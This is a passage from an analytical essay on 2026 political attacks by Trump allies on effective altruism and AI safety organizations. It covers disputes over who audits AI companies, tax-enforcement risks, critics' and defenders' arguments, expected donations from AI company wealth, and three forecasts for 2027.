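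EA-linked nonprofits could also lose their role in checking AI companies' systems. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which relays a Washington Post report of October 6, describes a dispute over who should do this work. The companies had worked for years with nonprofits from the Bay Area's AI safety community, but Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the largest American consulting firms to do the auditing. Sacks said on his podcast that this was a job for professional auditors, not nongovernmental organizations.

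In September, Sacks argued that METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it would set up an external evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to Sacks, but doesn't prove it. METR can still raise money and do research, though it would lose much of its influence if companies stopped giving it access.

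The government thus accepted the idea of outside checks while its allies tried to exclude the people who had developed them. Esther Peterson had similarly tried to use Kennedy's commission on women to sideline the National Woman's Party.

Officials also have more general powers over nonprofits. *Trump proposes putting political goals above objective criteria* (Kim, 2026) describes rules proposed in May that would give political appointees more control over federal grants. These rules would affect university researchers more than EA organizations, most of which rely on private donors.

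Tax enforcement is the bigger danger. Mondaq's *Knock-Knock* summarizes press reports that the administration wants criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to focus on left-leaning nonprofits, although the agency's manual forbids opening a case because of political affiliation. The article does not mention EA, but about 70 percent of respondents to EA's 2024 survey leaned left, so its organizations could easily attract attention. An investigation could also begin without a public announcement.

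Congress is a smaller risk than it was. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Paranoid White House Busted Freaking Out at MAGA Enemies Within*, so from January Republicans will no longer chair the committees that could demand EA groups' records. Trump will still control the IRS and the Justice Department.

### The critics' case

The critics mainly complain that a few rich, unelected people are steering AI policy. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concluded that the movement was run from the top and had no grassroots base.

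The Stanford Review adds that the people who warn about AI, investigate its accidents and run the companies often know one another. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an EA society in Exeter. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's group, and Christiano once lived with Amodei. On this view, METR's reports on AI companies are not the independent checks they appear to be.

The activist DataRepublican, who has published a map of EA's network, also argues that if any chance of extinction above zero outweighs everything else, effective altruists never have to explain how AI would kill everyone, and arguments about competition with China cannot persuade them. DataRepublican thinks nobody can calculate the value of the far future, and that people who claim they can will end up coercing everyone else. Dossier applies the objection to Anthropic, arguing that its executives have no right to put their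 own moral calculations above constitutional processes. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, went further and compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

Critics on the left also distrust elites. The New Republic gives the example of a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. An effective altruist might conclude, without giving the former prisoners a say, that this spending is wrong because the same money would save up to eight children a week if it bought malaria nets.

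The complaint about concentrated money is largely correct, because one couple supplied most of the philanthropic funding for AI safety after FTX. The claim that these donors act without public consent is weaker, because they paid for research, training and lobbying, but elected politicians decided what to do with the advice. Opponents of regulation also had a political fund of over $100 million.

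Sacks's evidence that donors manufactured public opinion is even weaker. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways, including press freedom, for that gap to measure the effect of EA's money.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the risks that billionaires discuss. If he is right, EA donors cannot have created most of the public's distrust, but the distrust also doesn't mean that the public supports their policies. Fear of catastrophe has since become common. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

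### The replies

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that technology had greatly improved human well-being and that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's unprecedented risks. This answers the accusation that it hates technology, but not the accusation about its size. Open Philanthropy has conceded elsewhere that AI safety needs more funders.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that EA should explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, because global health has received much more money for many years. Global health's funding lead may not last long, because Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are growing fast.

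Singer made a similar point to the Associated Press, calling the idea that EA is all about AI "a complete mischaracterization." In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) cites GiveWell's estimate that gifts to its recommended charities will save over 340,000 lives. He adds that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. But this group is small, and people who bother to learn about EA are more likely to be sympathetic.

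AI safety's defenders have responded differently from EA's leaders, who point to work on malaria and poverty. Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who promoted meaningful regulation, but that public opinion was on the regulators' side. Both replies are sensible, but each gives the two movements a reason to keep their distance from each other.

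The Economist called EA "admirable, but dangerous" in an editorial republished in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The editorial dismissed the charge that EA is a fanatical cult as too crude. It praised EA's charitable roots, respect for evidence and success in predicting rapid progress in AI, and noted that recent accidents resembled scenarios on old EA blogs.

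The Economist objects to both EA's method and its power. It argues that estimates involving trillions of future people have enormous margins of error, and that a small probability of extinction can outweigh the needs of people alive now. Adding up the interests of billions may also make people lose sight of one person's dignity. The Economist holds that when reasoning leads to an intolerable conclusion, one of the steps must be wrong, and it says effective altruists often enjoy such conclusions. They could reply that common moral intuitions have been wrong before.

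That reply would not address the paper's greater worry, that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. Effective altruists fear a machine that pursues a single, badly chosen goal, but a small group of people can do the same. The worry applies more to the companies that build AI than to charities that hand out grants. But EA cannot disown those companies entirely, because effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic and, in The Economist's view, probably sped up AI by adding competitors.

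### Why this differs from the period after FTX

EA's troubles after November 2022 began with a scandal and a loss of money, but officials attacked it in 2026 because they thought it was powerful enough to slow AI down. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can told AFP that EA was now large enough to influence the world, "and that's getting noticed." EA had also begun to grow again before the attacks.

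Attacks from outside may damage members' trust less than a scandal involving people they had admired. A movement can also gain recruits when an unpopular government denounces it. But the government has powers that members of the public angered by the news in 2022 lacked. Davenport's work on repression suggests that if the government used them, members might start to suspect one another or avoid public roles.

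After FTX collapsed, EA had one large funder left, which made it easier to help stranded grantees quickly. In 2026 that concentration of funding gives opponents an obvious target. A single tax inquiry into Coefficient Giving could unsettle hundreds of employees at other organizations, even if it found nothing wrong.

The personal ties that held the network together carry a similar risk, because critics can chart them and present them as a conspiracy. The members are also easy to caricature. Forlini notes that they are mostly male, white, young and highly educated, and that some have argued for open borders.

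### Money from AI companies

New donors could make EA's funders harder to isolate. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

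Even one percent of that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

Anthropic's staff are likely to be important donors because of the company's ties to EA. The Associated Press reports that its stock market listing is expected to create a class of wealthy employees who are unusually inclined to give. Singer thinks the sums that people at Anthropic and other AI companies have said they will donate could dramatically reduce extreme poverty. He wants the money to go to poverty and factory farming, which shows how uncertain AI safety's share is. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares towards a public benefit fund, but this is a corporate gift and separate from employees' giving.

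More donors would not necessarily make the field independent. If many of them hold shares in the same two companies, their wealth will rise and fall together. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Donors with most of their savings in Anthropic might fund technical research but hesitate to fund a campaign for a pause. Their gifts would also give critics more evidence that the industry pays for its own oversight.

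The government could reduce donations from Anthropic employees without acting against any charity, because export controls or a lost contract can lower the value of the company's shares. Effective altruists have already made plans around the FTX fortune, which existed mostly on paper, and it would be unwise to commit money from Anthropic shares before employees can sell them.

### Three forecasts for 2027

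The forecasts below are inferences. They depend on different conditions, and more than one could come true.

| Forecast | Condition | Signs to watch in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| EA and AI safety both keep growing | Officials stick to words, and AI company staff begin to give | New 10 percent pledges pass the 2022 total of 1,493; donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supply over half of AI safety grants |
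| Both retreat to a core | An agency acts against a major funder, or the expected AI wealth doesn't arrive | Coefficient Giving or a large grantee discloses a tax or criminal inquiry; applications to EA Global and new pledges both fall; several safety groups lay off staff for lack of money |
| AI safety separates from EA | Officials and companies accept safety measures but avoid people with EA ties | Companies hire consulting firms as auditors and end METR's access; groups without EA-linked money lead a major AI safety campaign; AI safety jobs increase while EA's pledges and attendance do not |

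AI safety seems most likely to separate from EA. Many people in AI safety had dropped the EA label before 2026, and the attacks give the rest a practical reason to do so. Demand for AI regulation has also spread to people who would never join EA. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

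But a new name may not satisfy opponents. Some of Trump's allies suspected that Humans First was a front for wealthy interests because effective altruists had been involved in starting it. Conservative groups may also be nervous about breaking with the president. After the midterm elections, the White House told more than 3,000 of them that it was monitoring their public statements, although The Daily Beast reports that a spokesperson denied this was a threat.

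Continued growth is plausible too, and could happen alongside separation if new donors care about AI but not EA. A retreat looks least likely while the attacks remain verbal, because fear of AI is widespread and the largest donors are still giving. It would probably take a serious legal case or a crash in AI shares to cause one. Even then, donors could still give to a charity that had lost its tax exemption, though it would cost them more, and Moskovitz and Tuna could afford to keep a smaller field going.
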